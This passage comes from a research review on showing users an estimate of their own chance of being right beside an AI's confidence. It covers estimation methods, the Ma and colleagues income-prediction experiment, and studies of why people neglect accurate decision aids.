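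The method needed 140 answers per expert for seven kinds of skin lesion and 800 for ten categories of everyday photographs, plus 700 more in each case to tune a setting. On the photographs, it came within about 0.3 percentage points of the best trained system. With two of the three image models tested, it beat every trained system on the skin images, although the nine skin "experts" were simulated. Bary and colleagues note that their method assumes an expert is equally good on every case of a given kind. On a yes-or-no question, it can't distinguish cases, because both answers are plausible whenever the model is unsure, and the expert's record on "yes or no" is just their overall accuracy. An income display would have to group cases by something else, such as occupation, leaving fewer answers in each group.

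**Averages over many people.** A new user has no record, but other people may have judged the same kinds of cases. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true category. With ten categories the table has 100 entries, too many to estimate from a handful of cases. The method therefore starts by assuming that people are about as accurate as the AI, then adjusts the table using the human answers.

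Ten labeled cases were enough for the combined answers to work well. In one pairing on everyday photographs, the error rate was 4.6% for people, 6.1% for the AI and 2.9% for the two combined. For each image, the researchers drew one label at random from the many people who had judged it, so the table describes a typical online worker rather than any individual. An average like this is available before a new user has answered anything and can show which cases people find hard, but it gives the strongest and weakest users the same figure.

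A system can also learn from many people and then adapt to one. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a single network on ten experts. For each expert, the network takes a short record of images, correct answers and the expert's answers, and predicts whether the expert will be right on a new image. They found that 50 to 100 training answers per expert were enough for the final system to perform nearly as well as one trained on complete data. The system also worked for five experts whose answers were not used in training.

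But all ten experts were artificial. Each was always right on some categories and always wrong on the rest, which is the easiest pattern to learn from a few examples. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that inconsistent errors in the short record can make the results much worse. Real people are inconsistent on borderline cases, which is where a competence estimate would be most useful.

**Recalibrated self-confidence.** If users' confidence is informative but exaggerated, the system can correct it by counting how often they are right at each confidence level. A user who is right 70% of the time when they say "90%" would see 70%. Yáñez and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate from past answers how much weight to give reported confidence. They had 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists, only about three each, so they could fit a correction for neuroscientists in general but not for individuals.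 A personal correction on a five-point scale, accurate to about 10 points at each level, would take roughly 21 answers per level, or just over 100 total.

Recalibration can correct confidence ratings that are too high or too low, but it can't make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Applied to the journal editors, it would turn every level of confidence into roughly the same figure, close to their overall accuracy of 36%. It also requires users to state their confidence before they see any advice, so the estimate can't be shown together with the case. Its advantage is that self-confidence can reflect things the user knows and the system doesn't.

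**Models of human correctness from learning to defer.** Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system either answers a case itself or hands it to a person. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) places it among systems where only one of the two handles each case, unlike human oversight, where a person reviews the machine's answer. To choose well, the system needs to know whether it or the person is more likely to be right, so in principle it already contains an estimate of the person's competence.

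In practice, a system's estimate of a person's chance of being right may be unusable, even when the system hands the right cases to that person. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, examined a standard method that treats "defer to the person" as one more possible answer and divides a total probability of 100% among all the answers. If the share for deferring is q, the person's implied chance of being right is q / (1 − q). This gives 67% when q is 0.4, but an impossible 150% when q is 0.6.

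Such impossible values appeared for 39.4% of the images in their simulation. Even after they capped those values at 100%, the estimates were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for their own method, which estimates the person's chance of being right separately. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) later proposed a repaired version of the standard approach that can also estimate an expert's accuracy. Anyone displaying a number from such a system should check the number itself and not rely on the system's overall accuracy.

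These models can pick up finer patterns than a count by category, but they need far more data. Bary and colleagues' comparison models trained on 8,000 answers per expert for the skin images and 50,000 for the photographs. On the photographs, the strongest type needed at least 11,000 answers per expert to beat the simple count reliably. Few workplaces could collect that many answers from one person, and researchers usually simulate them. Even studies that start from real people's answers often rearrange them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) merges many people's photo labels into three composite "experts" and adds artificial weak spots to each.

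| Method | Answers needed from the user | What else it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user (Ma and colleagues) | 20, plus rule editing | Thousands of solved cases with a few clear attributes | Large sampling error; calibration untested |
| Past accuracy on similar cases (Bary and colleagues) | 140–800, plus 700 for tuning | A way to group cases | Treats all cases in a group alike |
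| Average over many people (Kerrigan and colleagues) | None | Other people's answers, from about ten upward | Same figure for every user |
| Shared model adapted to the user (Ramgolam and colleagues) | About 50 | Similar records from other people | Tested only on artificial, consistent experts |
| Recalibrated self-confidence (Yáñez and colleagues) | About 100 for a personal correction | A confidence rating before any advice | No help if confidence is uninformative |
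| Learning to defer (Verma and Nalisnick) | Thousands | Retraining when the users change | Probabilities may be invalid or miscalibrated |

All of these methods also need the right answers to past cases, except a variant by Kerrigan and colleagues that infers those answers from the pattern of human and AI answers. When the "right answer" is an opinion, such as a senior colleague's diagnosis, the estimate measures how often the user agrees with that colleague.

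For a new display, the most practical starting point is probably the average accuracy of similar users on similar cases, adjusted toward the individual's own accuracy as their answers accumulate. This method works before a new user has answered anything, and the data requirements above suggest that a more personal estimate would be mostly noise for about the first hundred cases.

### Checking an estimate before anyone sees it

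The designer needs test cases that have known answers and were not used to build the estimate. The designer should draw them at random from the work the display will support, rather than pick interesting ones. Users answer the cases without seeing the AI's advice, and before each answer the system records its estimate of the user's chance of being right. The designer can then run the following checks.

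To check calibration, the designer groups the cases by estimate and counts how often users were right in each group. Users should be right about 65% of the time where the gauge would have shown 60–70%. With 100 answers in a group, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so a small gap between the estimate and the actual rate may be chance. The average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is the expected calibration error, which was 7.6 or 3.0 points in the study by Verma and Nalisnick. For the reason given earlier, the designer should repeat the check separately at high and low AI confidence.

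**Discrimination** is how often a case the user got right has a higher estimate than a case the same user got wrong, counting ties as half. A useless estimate scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. Both cases must come from the same user because pooling users can inflate the score. If one user always sees 90% and is right 90% of the time, and another always sees 60% and is right 60% of the time, neither estimate separates that user's right answers from their wrong ones. But pairs drawn from both users together score 70%, because more of the right answers come from the stronger user. The correlation of 0.482 has the same flaw.

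The designer should check the cases where the user and the AI disagree separately, by counting how often the one with the higher figure was right. Users' accuracy in these cases should not be judged against the gauge's own figure because, as the earlier formula showed, users are usually right less often when the AI disagrees.

That share should be higher than under three simpler policies: always following the AI, comparing AI confidence with the user's overall accuracy, and comparing it with the average accuracy of all users. If it isn't higher than under the last two, the personal estimate isn't worth the extra effort. When people and the AI disagree on 35% of cases, about 290 answers yield 100 disagreements, enough to measure the share to within about 5 points. Pooling answers from many users makes this feasible, but the result then measures the method's overall accuracy, not its accuracy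 for any one person.

**User groups.** An estimate can be calibrated overall but wrong for every user. For example, a gauge might show everyone 70% when experienced staff are right 80% of the time and new staff 60%. If the two groups are the same size, the gauge will look perfectly calibrated. Estimates averaged over many people are especially prone to this problem. The designer should repeat the calibration check for groups that might differ, such as new and experienced staff or people working in a second language. The 30 people in the 2023 test all lived in the United States and judged American incomes, so their results are weak evidence about users who don't know the American job market.

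**Change over time.** Ma and colleagues kept their model of each user fixed, which was reasonable because the experiment was short and nobody learned the right answers. They note that a fixed model would not be adequate in real work, where people change as they see more cases and get used to the AI. An estimate based on a user's first month may be too low by the sixth if the user has improved, or too high if they have come to rely on the AI and lost practice.

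When a display shows the AI's answer immediately, users no longer give unaided answers, so changes in their unaided accuracy are hard to detect. One remedy is to hide the AI's advice on a random share of cases until the user has given a first answer. Confirming that a user's accuracy has risen from 70% to 80% takes about 150 such answers before the change and 150 after. If the system hides the advice on one case in ten, each set of 150 takes 1,500 cases to collect, so changes will usually be detectable across a group of users long before they are detectable in one person's record.

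## The experiment that put both estimates on the screen

After testing their competence estimate on 30 people, Ma and colleagues showed it to 59 new users, who judged strangers' incomes with the estimate beside the AI's confidence for each case. Four other groups judged the same strangers' incomes under different conditions. Most of the direct evidence on this display comes from those 59 people.

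### Five groups and twenty cases

The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They received 293 complete responses and kept 289 after checking that participants had paid attention to the instructions. Everyone lived in the United States, spoke English as a first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. A session took about 20 minutes and paid about $9.34 an hour, with a 50-cent bonus for anyone who got more than 80% of the answers right.

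After a tutorial and two practice cases with the correct answers, all participants judged 20 strangers without help and edited their if-then rules, as in the earlier test. Every group did this, so it can't explain later differences between the groups.

Everyone then judged the same 20 new strangers, in shuffled order. The AI was a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted attributes and turns the total into a probability. The researchers picked cases on which the AI was right 14 times out of 20, to match the 70% that unaided people had scored in a pilot. The AI's confidence averaged 60% on ten of the cases, of which it got six right, and 80% on the other ten, of which it got eight right. Its confidence therefore matched its accuracy by design, and neither the person nor the AI was much more accurate than the other. These conditions favor a display that helps people choose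 between the two.

One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The side-by-side group saw the recommendation, both gauges and the sentence about whether the user or the AI was more likely to be right.

For the last two groups, the system made the same comparison but did not show it to users. In the changed-order group, when the user had the higher figure, the system asked for their answer before showing the AI's. When the AI had the higher figure, its recommendation appeared at once. The hidden-answer group always saw an explanation of how the attributes had influenced the AI's prediction, but saw the prediction itself only when the AI had the higher figure. The user made the final decision in every group.

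Ma and colleagues designed these silent versions to use the effects of seeing advice early or late. When the AI is more likely to be correct, seeing its answer early anchors the user's judgment, and when the user is more likely to be correct, delaying or withholding the answer encourages independent thinking.

### A gain of less than one case

The last column of the table is a rough 95% interval for the gain over AI confidence alone, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

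| Group | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | p-value against AI confidence only | Gain over AI confidence only, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 72.1% | 11.3 | | |
| AI confidence only | 59 | 72.0% | 9.9 | | |
| Side-by-side display | 59 | 75.8% | 7.8 | .078 | 0.6 to 7.0 |
| Changed order | 56 | 76.7% | 8.5 | .027 | 1.3 to 8.1 |
| Hidden answer | 56 | 75.4% | 7.2 | .078 | 0.2 to 6.6 |

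Accuracy was 3.8 percentage points higher with the side-by-side display than with AI confidence alone, or about 0.8 of a case in 20. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rough interval still excludes zero, probably because it does not correct for multiple comparisons. Ma and colleagues used a rank-based test and describe making that correction. The data are about as consistent with a gain too small to matter as with a gain of 7 points.

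Only the changed-order group clearly did better than the group shown AI confidence alone. This doesn't show that changing the order works better than the side-by-side display, because the difference between those two groups was 0.9 points, about a fifth of a case, and well within the noise.

On average, all three groups that used the comparison did better than the AI (70%) and better than people working alone (72.1%), so Ma and colleagues report complementary performance. The group with the side-by-side display scored 3.7 points higher than people working alone, with a rough interval of 0.2 to 7.2. The researchers say the improvement is not "remarkable" and attribute this to the small number of cases that only the person or only the AI could get right.

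Unaided participants were right on 80% of the 14 cases that the AI got right, or about 11.2. They scored 72.1% overall, or 14.4 out of 20, so they were also right on about 3.2 of the six cases that the AI got wrong. The average person therefore had about six complementary cases, fewer than the roughly eight that independent errors would produce. Someone who always picked the right source would have scored about 17.2, or 86%. The side-by-side group scored 15.2, about a quarter of the way from the unaided score to that ceiling.

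Showing only the AI's confidence, which is the display most designers would use, left accuracy where it was without any AI. People who saw this display agreed with the AI more when it was right, but also when it was wrong, and the two effects canceled out. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, similarly found that high stated confidence made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, including incorrect ones, while low confidence led them to reject some accurate ones.

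### Agreement with wrong advice

Ma and colleagues measured trust as the share of cases in which a participant's final answer matched the AI's. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its confidence agreed with it more often than the changed-order group (p = .017) and the hidden-answer group (p < .001). They also agreed with it more often than the side-by-side group, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = .07). When the AI was right, none of these three groups differed significantly from the confidence-only group. Comparing the two estimates therefore seems to have reduced over-reliance without detectably increasing under-reliance.

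However, agreement also includes answers that people reached independently. By the estimate above, people working alone gave the AI's wrong answer on about 46% of the cases it got wrong. The standard formula would count this as 46% over-reliance, even though they never saw the AI's advice. People in the hidden-answer group could likewise "agree" with recommendations that the system had withheld. The experiment didn't collect first answers from the side-by-side group, so there is no way to separate these matches from cases where people switched to the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues did collect first answers in their 2024 follow-up.

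In all three groups, participants also agreed with the AI more often when its figure was the higher of the two (p < .001). They might have behaved much the same way without the comparison. The AI's figure tends to be the higher one when its confidence is high, and its confidence is high for strangers whose attributes point clearly to one answer, such as a married manager with a master's degree. Most people would give the AI's answer for that stranger anyway. Ma and colleagues report this split only for the three groups that used the comparison. The same split for the group that saw only the AI's confidence would have shown how much of the pattern was due to the gauges.

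### Two confident mistakes

Ma and colleagues also broke the results down by whether the AI was confident and whether it was right. The table compares each group with the group that saw only the AI's confidence. The case counts reflect how the researchers selected the cases.

| AI confidence and answer | Cases | Side-by-side display | Changed order | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70%, right | 8 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
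| Above 70%, wrong | 2 | More accurate (p = .005) | More accurate (p = .022) | More accurate (p = .056) |
| Below 70%, right | 6 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less accurate (p = .032) |
| Below 70%, wrong | 4 | No significant difference | More accurate (p = .088) | More accurate (p < .001) |

The side-by-side display made a detectable difference only when the AI was confident and wrong, which happened in two of the 20 cases. If the whole gain of 0.8 of a case came from those two, accuracy on them would have to be about 38 percentage points higher than with AI confidence alone. Some of the gain may have come from the other 18 cases, in amounts too small to detect.

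The p-value of .005 reflects differences between people, not between cases, so it is very little evidence of what would happen with a different pair of confident mistakes. Perhaps both strangers had something about them that people notice and the model underweights. A designer whose AI makes a few hundred confident mistakes a year should not assume that the display will help users catch a similar share of them.

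The way the system calculates the competence estimate makes this result harder to explain, because the gauges may not help users when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is 80% sure that a stranger earns over $50,000, and the stranger doesn't. If 80% is accurate for people like this stranger, about eight of the ten most similar people in the AI's data do earn that much. A user whose rules say "under" for all ten will be right about only two of them and get a very low estimate, so the display will favor the AI even though "under" is correct for the stranger. A user whose rules say "over" for all ten will be right about eight and roughly tie with the AI, so the gauges won't help that user avoid the AI's mistake.

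The gauges could still have helped if the AI's confidence was too high for that kind of stranger, or if users' rules drew a useful distinction among the ten neighbors. Alternatively, a second gauge may make people more willing to trust their own judgment, whatever figure it shows. That should have made them agree less often with correct advice, so the lack of a detectable drop is some evidence against it. But most people would have answered correctly in those cases anyway, so a small drop would be easy to miss.

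The three versions that used the comparison also differed from one another, but only when the system rated the user as more likely to be correct than the AI. In those cases, when the AI was wrong, the side-by-side group was less accurate than the hidden-answer group (p < .05) and somewhat less accurate than the changed-order group (p < .1). The side-by-side group had read the AI's recommendation before answering, whereas the changed-order group saw it only afterward and the hidden-answer group never saw it. When the AI was right, the hidden-answer group did worst because it never received the AI's advice. Ma and colleagues think this group also became generally skeptical of the AI after its answer was hidden so often.

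When the system rated the AI higher, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. In those cases the changed-order group saw only the AI's recommendation, so adding two gauges and a sentence favoring the AI had no detectable benefit.

### How people used the gauges

At the end of the session, Ma and colleagues asked the side-by-side group how they had used the two figures. They sorted the replies into five kinds, and the counts add up to all 59 participants.

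| Reported use of the figures | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed whichever figure was higher | 19 | 32% |
| Ignored the figures | 15 | 25% |
| Reconsidered their answer after seeing the figures | 10 | 17% |
| Compared the figures only when they disagreed with the AI | 9 | 15% |
| Looked at the figures only when unsure | 6 | 10% |

About half the group, 28 people, used the comparison roughly as intended, either on every case or on every disagreement. The nine who used it only on disagreements lost nothing, since when the person and the AI agree, it doesn't matter whose answer is used. The six who looked only when unsure couldn't be corrected by the display when they were sure but wrong.

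In response to a separate question about the estimates, fourteen people (23%) doubted them, and one participant called the estimate "just a guess" from a system that didn't know them. Eight felt more confident when they agreed with the AI and their own estimate was high. Six said that a low estimate for the AI had made them realize it could be wrong. Five (8%) lost some confidence after seeing low estimates for themselves.

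These are participants' own accounts, given in response to open questions after 20 cases. Participants who said they followed the higher figure may not have done so consistently, and some who said they ignored the gauges may have been influenced anyway. The experiment recorded the figures and the final answers, so researchers could check the accounts against behavior, but the published analysis doesn't do so.

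On the same survey's seven-point scales, the side-by-side group rated its system as more complex than the group that saw only AI confidence did (p < .001), although average ratings in every group were low to neutral. Participants generally thought it acceptable for a system to estimate their chance of being right, but the changed-order group, which never saw such an estimate, found this more acceptable than the side-by-side group did (p < .01). Ratings of trust in the AI, autonomy, satisfaction, trust in the estimates and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly between groups.

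### Missing comparison groups

Ma and colleagues didn't include a group that saw the same screen with meaningless numbers, which an experiment on a new display needs. The second gauge could have shown each participant in that group another person's estimates, or their own estimates shuffled between cases. If that group had also reached about 76%, the gain would have come from the presence of the second gauge and not from the estimates it showed. Without that group, the experiment tests the display as a whole and can't show that a more accurate estimate would help more.

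It also lacks a benchmark in which the system automatically takes the answer of whichever party has the higher figure. The numbers already given allow a rough estimate of how that policy would score. The average participant and the AI are both right on about 11.2 of the 20 cases. In the earlier test on the same 20 strangers, the comparison picked the right source in 76.4% of complementary cases, which adds about 4.6 right answers for a total of 15.8, or 79%. With the 0.7 threshold, the rate was 66.7%, which gives a total of 15.2, or 76%.

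By this calculation, people with both gauges (75.8%) did about as well as a simple threshold rule that needs no competence estimate, and about three points worse than if they had followed the comparison on their own screens. The calculation combines two groups of people, so the three-point gap may not be real. Still, it suggests that the competence estimate was good enough to support a larger gain, and that people lost some of that gain by choosing for themselves. People who saw only AI confidence could have scored about 76% by answering first and then applying the threshold rule, but they scored 72.0%.

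The evidence for the silent versions also has gaps. No group answered first on every case, so the changed-order group's higher accuracy might come just from answering first on some cases, not from using the comparison to choose which ones. The hidden-answer group always received explanations, which the group that saw only AI confidence did not, so hiding the recommendation was not the only difference between them.

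The experiment differed from real work in at least two ways. On each case, the researchers asked participants whether they or the AI was more likely to be right. Few real interfaces would ask this, and the question probably made people pay more attention to the gauges. Participants did better on cases where they agreed with the system about who was more likely to be right, but that may be because some cases are easier to judge in every respect. Participants also received no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't find out whether the second gauge deserved trust. A loan officer who used the display for a year would find out, and might then rely on the gauge more than these participants did or stop looking at it.

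Ma and colleagues warn against applying the results to experts or to decisions with serious consequences. They don't know whether their method can model experts' abilities, and its rules would not suit cases made up of text or images.

### Related experiments since 2023

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication. No published experiment appears to have shown experts, or people working with a language model, an estimate of their own chance of being right on each case beside the AI's. Several newer studies use the same kind of task or test part of the idea.

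*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) also used income prediction, with 272 participants and a cutoff of $80,000. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 test cases. One group saw the AI's confidence, and another saw how often it had been right about similar people. The second figure resembles a competence estimate, but it describes the AI, and nothing on the screen described the user. Participants who saw any information about the AI's performance were more accurate than those who saw none, and both kinds helped people tell when to trust the AI.

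This is a better result for AI confidence than the 2023 experiment found. Participants in the newer study had ten practice cases, learned after every answer whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus of up to $4, as much as their basic pay. This gave them the chance and a reason to learn what the figures meant. The AI was also more accurate, so there was more to gain by accepting its advice. The researchers chose four of the AI's eight mistakes to be ones it made confidently, which is still few but twice as many as in 2023.

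People can also make the case-by-case comparison without any estimate from the system. In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) had 240 participants decide which income predictions to make themselves and which to hand to an AI. Participants first rated their own general ability and the AI's, then rated both on individual cases. Their case-by-case ratings stayed close to their general beliefs, especially about themselves. They tended to rate the AI higher on particular cases than they had in general, but this bias disappeared when they saw how well the AI performed for different kinds of people.

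This supports one premise of the side-by-side display, that people don't adjust their view of themselves enough from case to case. But differences between participants' ratings on a case and their general beliefs affected what they delegated more than how well they and the AI performed together. Some of the added information strengthened the effect on delegation without improving results. A display can therefore change whether people rely on themselves or the AI without changing accuracy much.

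In the second study of *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 159 participants judged 20 incomes alone, learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and then judged 20 more as the main task. For the second set, one group had no AI, one answered before seeing the AI's advice, and one received AI help tailored to their confidence. Both groups with AI were more accurate than the group without it. Cau and Spano attribute this to participants agreeing too much with the AI rather than weighing its advice critically. The feedback assessed participants' confidence overall and did not estimate how likely they were to be correct on each case.

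*The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for describing both parties. The study was preregistered, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. Showing the AI's uncertainty did not improve team performance compared with showing only its recommendations. Adding guidance on what people and the AI are each good at significantly increased how often people were right to rely on themselves, and improved team performance to some extent. This is the same kind of benefit as in 2023, when the display mainly helped people resist wrong advice. But this guidance described people and the AI in general. It takes far less work to produce than a competence estimate, and nobody has compared the two.

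Studies of experts using language models have so far measured reliance without showing people an estimate of their own likely correctness. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because the researchers had the unaided answers, they could count how often physicians chose correctly between their own answer and the model's when only one was right, which the 2023 experiment could not do. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when only the model was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when only they were right. In both situations they ended up with the wrong answer about a third of the time, and those are the cases where an accurate comparison of their likely correctness with the model's could help most.

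The physicians' results also show why a new cue on the screen needs testing both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted right answers 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without a citation. A high figure on the AI's gauge could also make users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

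*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering with AI teammates, compared how accurate people and AI were on each question. The AI led by more than 20 points on 45% of the questions, and the two were roughly level on about 26%. People still made poor use of the AI in some situations. Under-reliance reached 64.5% when one AI teammate backed a person's wrong answer and another gave the right one. Participants did not have the accuracy figures while choosing whom to believe, because the figures were calculated afterward from everyone's responses.

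## Why people ignore the comparison, and what gets them to use it

In the 2023 income-prediction experiment, 25% of the people who saw both gauges said they had ignored the figures, and 23% doubted the estimates. People can go wrong in two ways even when the comparison is accurate. They make an appraisal error when they misjudge whether they or the machine is more accurate, and an intent error when they know which is more accurate but still don't rely on it.

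A side-by-side display can correct only appraisal errors, because it adds only information about who is more likely to be right. Suppose a user thinks they are right on 80% of cases like the current one, and the display shows 60% for them and 75% for the AI. If they believe the figures, they have a reason to use the AI's answer. A user who already knew the AI was better but still wanted to decide alone learns nothing that would change their mind.

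Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) made an early version of this distinction in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. They also listed recognition errors, in which people don't notice that they could use either the machine or their own judgment. Two labeled gauges should prevent most of these errors.

A designer can find out which error users are making by asking them, before they give a final answer, whether they or the AI is more likely to be right. Users who wrongly name themselves have made an appraisal error, while those who correctly name the AI and then overrule it have made an intent error.

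### Seeing the scores and choosing oneself

Psychologists were telling people how many errors they and a machine had made long before anyone built a display that compares the two on each case. In 1999, Moes and colleagues showed college students that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, but 67% of the students still chose to ignore the aid's decisions. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) report this result and similar experiments of their own in *A Framework of Automation Use*.

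In those experiments, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. For each photograph, the students said whether they had seen a soldier, rated their confidence and then saw the answer of a "contrast detector". At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with each right answer earning a 50-cent cafeteria coupon. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

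The choice cost them little money. If a student had made 40 errors in 200 and the detector 20, the student would have earned an average of $4.50 by choosing the detector, instead of $4.00. People might choose differently when a wrong answer has much worse consequences for them or someone else.

The students also explained their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves, which is an appraisal error if the detector was better. Others gave reasons unrelated to accuracy. One student thought any reward should depend on "how well I did or didn't do." About 17% of those working with an automated aid, and 44% of those working with a human one, felt this kind of moral obligation to rely on themselves, which accuracy figures don't address.

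When students learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% justified choosing their own answers by saying that the aid would not earn them more. This was correct, but it gave them no reason to prefer their own answers. People seem to rely on their own judgment unless they have a reason not to. In a 2002 article on visual-detection experiments, Dzindolet's group reported a general bias toward self-reliance.

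Before starting, students predicted that an automated aid would make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human aid about 46, so low expectations of machines don't explain this bias. People who expect a nearly perfect machine may be disappointed by one that is merely better than they are.

It probably also matters whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. These students had committed to an answer before seeing the detector's. In a similar experiment where the aid's answer came first, Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants relied on the aid too much. They were wrong on 27% of cases when the aid was wrong and on 13% when it was right. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but the 67% and 81% figures are poor predictions for a display that shows the AI's advice immediately.

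### What training adds to feedback

In *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried to reduce appraisal errors by giving participants feedback on accuracy, and intent errors by training them in how an optimal decision-maker would choose between their own performance and the machine's.

Disuse, meaning reliance on oneself when the machine was more accurate, was 84% among participants who received neither feedback nor training, 55% with feedback alone, and 29% with both. Feedback alone removed about a third of the disuse, and adding training removed almost as much again.

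The 55% may include participants who saw the scores but did not believe they would hold in future, so it is not necessarily the rate of intent errors. The 29% who still chose themselves had both the information and the rule for using it. A designer who adds a competence estimate without teaching people how to use it should therefore expect many of them to keep deciding as they did before.

### How feedback can backfire

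Feedback can also make people less willing to follow good advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, had people judge from three grades whether a student had made the honors roll. The rule they supplied, to say yes to anyone with at least two A's, was right 70% of the time. Some participants also read that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants still departed from the rule and scored lower than it would have. Those who received feedback during the task departed from the rule more than those who received none.

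Arkes and colleagues suggested that feedback encourages people to change strategy after a wrong answer. A rule that is right 70% of the time fails on three cases in ten, so people who follow it keep finding reasons to drop it. Trying to guess which cases those are lowers accuracy. Someone who overrules the rule on a random 30% of cases is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

A side-by-side display has the same weakness. In the 2023 test, comparing the two probabilities picked the wrong source in about 24% of complementary cases. A user who learned the right answer each time would notice these failures and might give up on the comparison after two in a row.

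Knowing the subject doesn't protect people from this mistake. In another experiment from 1986, participants guessed which of three baseball players had won an annual award, with the help of a rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and did worse. In the same research, stronger motivation also led people to use the rule less.

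Professionals also ignore good aids. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes an emergency room where doctors at first had to use an accurate formula for diagnosing heart disease. Once it became optional, they used it for 2.8% of patients. One explanation is that doctors can't tell from a formula's average accuracy whether it would be right about a particular patient when they would be wrong. Per-case figures partly address this problem, so there is reason to hope that a side-by-side display will work better than the error counts in these older experiments.

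### Misjudging the disagreements

Sieck and Arkes also measured how badly people misjudge the cases where it matters whether they rely on their own judgment or a statistical equation. Their participants used five facts, such as age and religious attendance, to predict whether survey respondents thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They could click a button to see the equation's prediction and its probability of being right. The equation was right on 74% of the cases from which the experiment drew, while people working without it were right on about 61%. People who had the button clicked it on only 30–43% of cases and were right on 65% overall.

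Afterward, participants estimated how often they had been right when they and the equation disagreed. The instructions included a reminder that exactly one of the two must have been right each time. Those who got no feedback estimated 61%, and those who got feedback during practice estimated 49%. The true figure was about 25% in both groups. One participant wrote, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling."

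A competence estimate alone might not correct this. A gauge showing 61% would be accurate for the average participant and would match what the first group already believed about their disagreements. That group would also need to know that people are right less often when a more accurate source disagrees with them.

In a second experiment, Sieck and Arkes showed some participants a bar graph of their average confidence beside their actual accuracy, with separate bars for disagreements with the equation. The graph had no detectable effect on overconfidence or on use of the equation. A simpler method that worked better was to ask participants, every 40 cases during practice, whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the test that followed, participants who had been asked this viewed the equation on 39–48% of cases, compared with 26–29% for those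 who had not. But their share of right answers barely changed.

The third experiment made the feedback harder to ignore. After looking at their graph, participants had to enter from memory their average confidence, their accuracy and how far they should adjust their confidence. They couldn't continue until every entry was right. They then viewed the equation in 68% of cases, compared with 48% in a control group without feedback, and got 68% of answers right instead of 64%. Their overconfidence fell from 10 points to 6.

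This is good evidence that overconfidence is one cause of neglect, because the feedback was only about the participants, who had not yet seen the equation. It also suggests that people can look at an accurate figure about themselves without taking it in. But even the third group left the equation closed in about a third of cases, although opening it took one click.

### When people do rely selectively

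Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, report more hopeful results. In most of their experiments, students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On easy trials, many dots moved together and students were right about 95% of the time. On hard trials, almost all the movement was random and they scored about 52%, barely better than guessing. An algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, and students were told this in the instructions. The best strategy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy trials and follow it on hard ones.

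In the second and third experiments, participants had to press a key and wait one second for the algorithm's answer. In the third, half also read a hint that they would get 70% of the hard images right if they used the algorithm on them.

| | Easy trials | Hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Typical accuracy without help | 95% | 52% |
| Algorithm's stated accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Requests, second experiment | 8% | 30–40% |
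| Requests, third experiment, no hint | 11% | 47% |
| Requests, third experiment, with hint | 17% | 56% |

Participants responded to the difference in accuracy. When they asked for advice on a hard trial, they also tended to take it, and average agreement was at least 83% in every group.

In this task, the algorithm led by 18 points on one kind of trial and people led by 25 points on the other. Participants could also see which kind they were facing, so they hardly needed an estimate of their own competence. Liang's participants could use the algorithm where they were weak and still do half the work themselves, whereas the best policy in the honors-roll task was to obey the rule every time, which left people with nothing to contribute. Income judgments are harder to divide this way because a case that a person will get wrong may look just like one they will get right. A side-by-side display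 therefore has to provide the signal that Liang's participants got from the dots.

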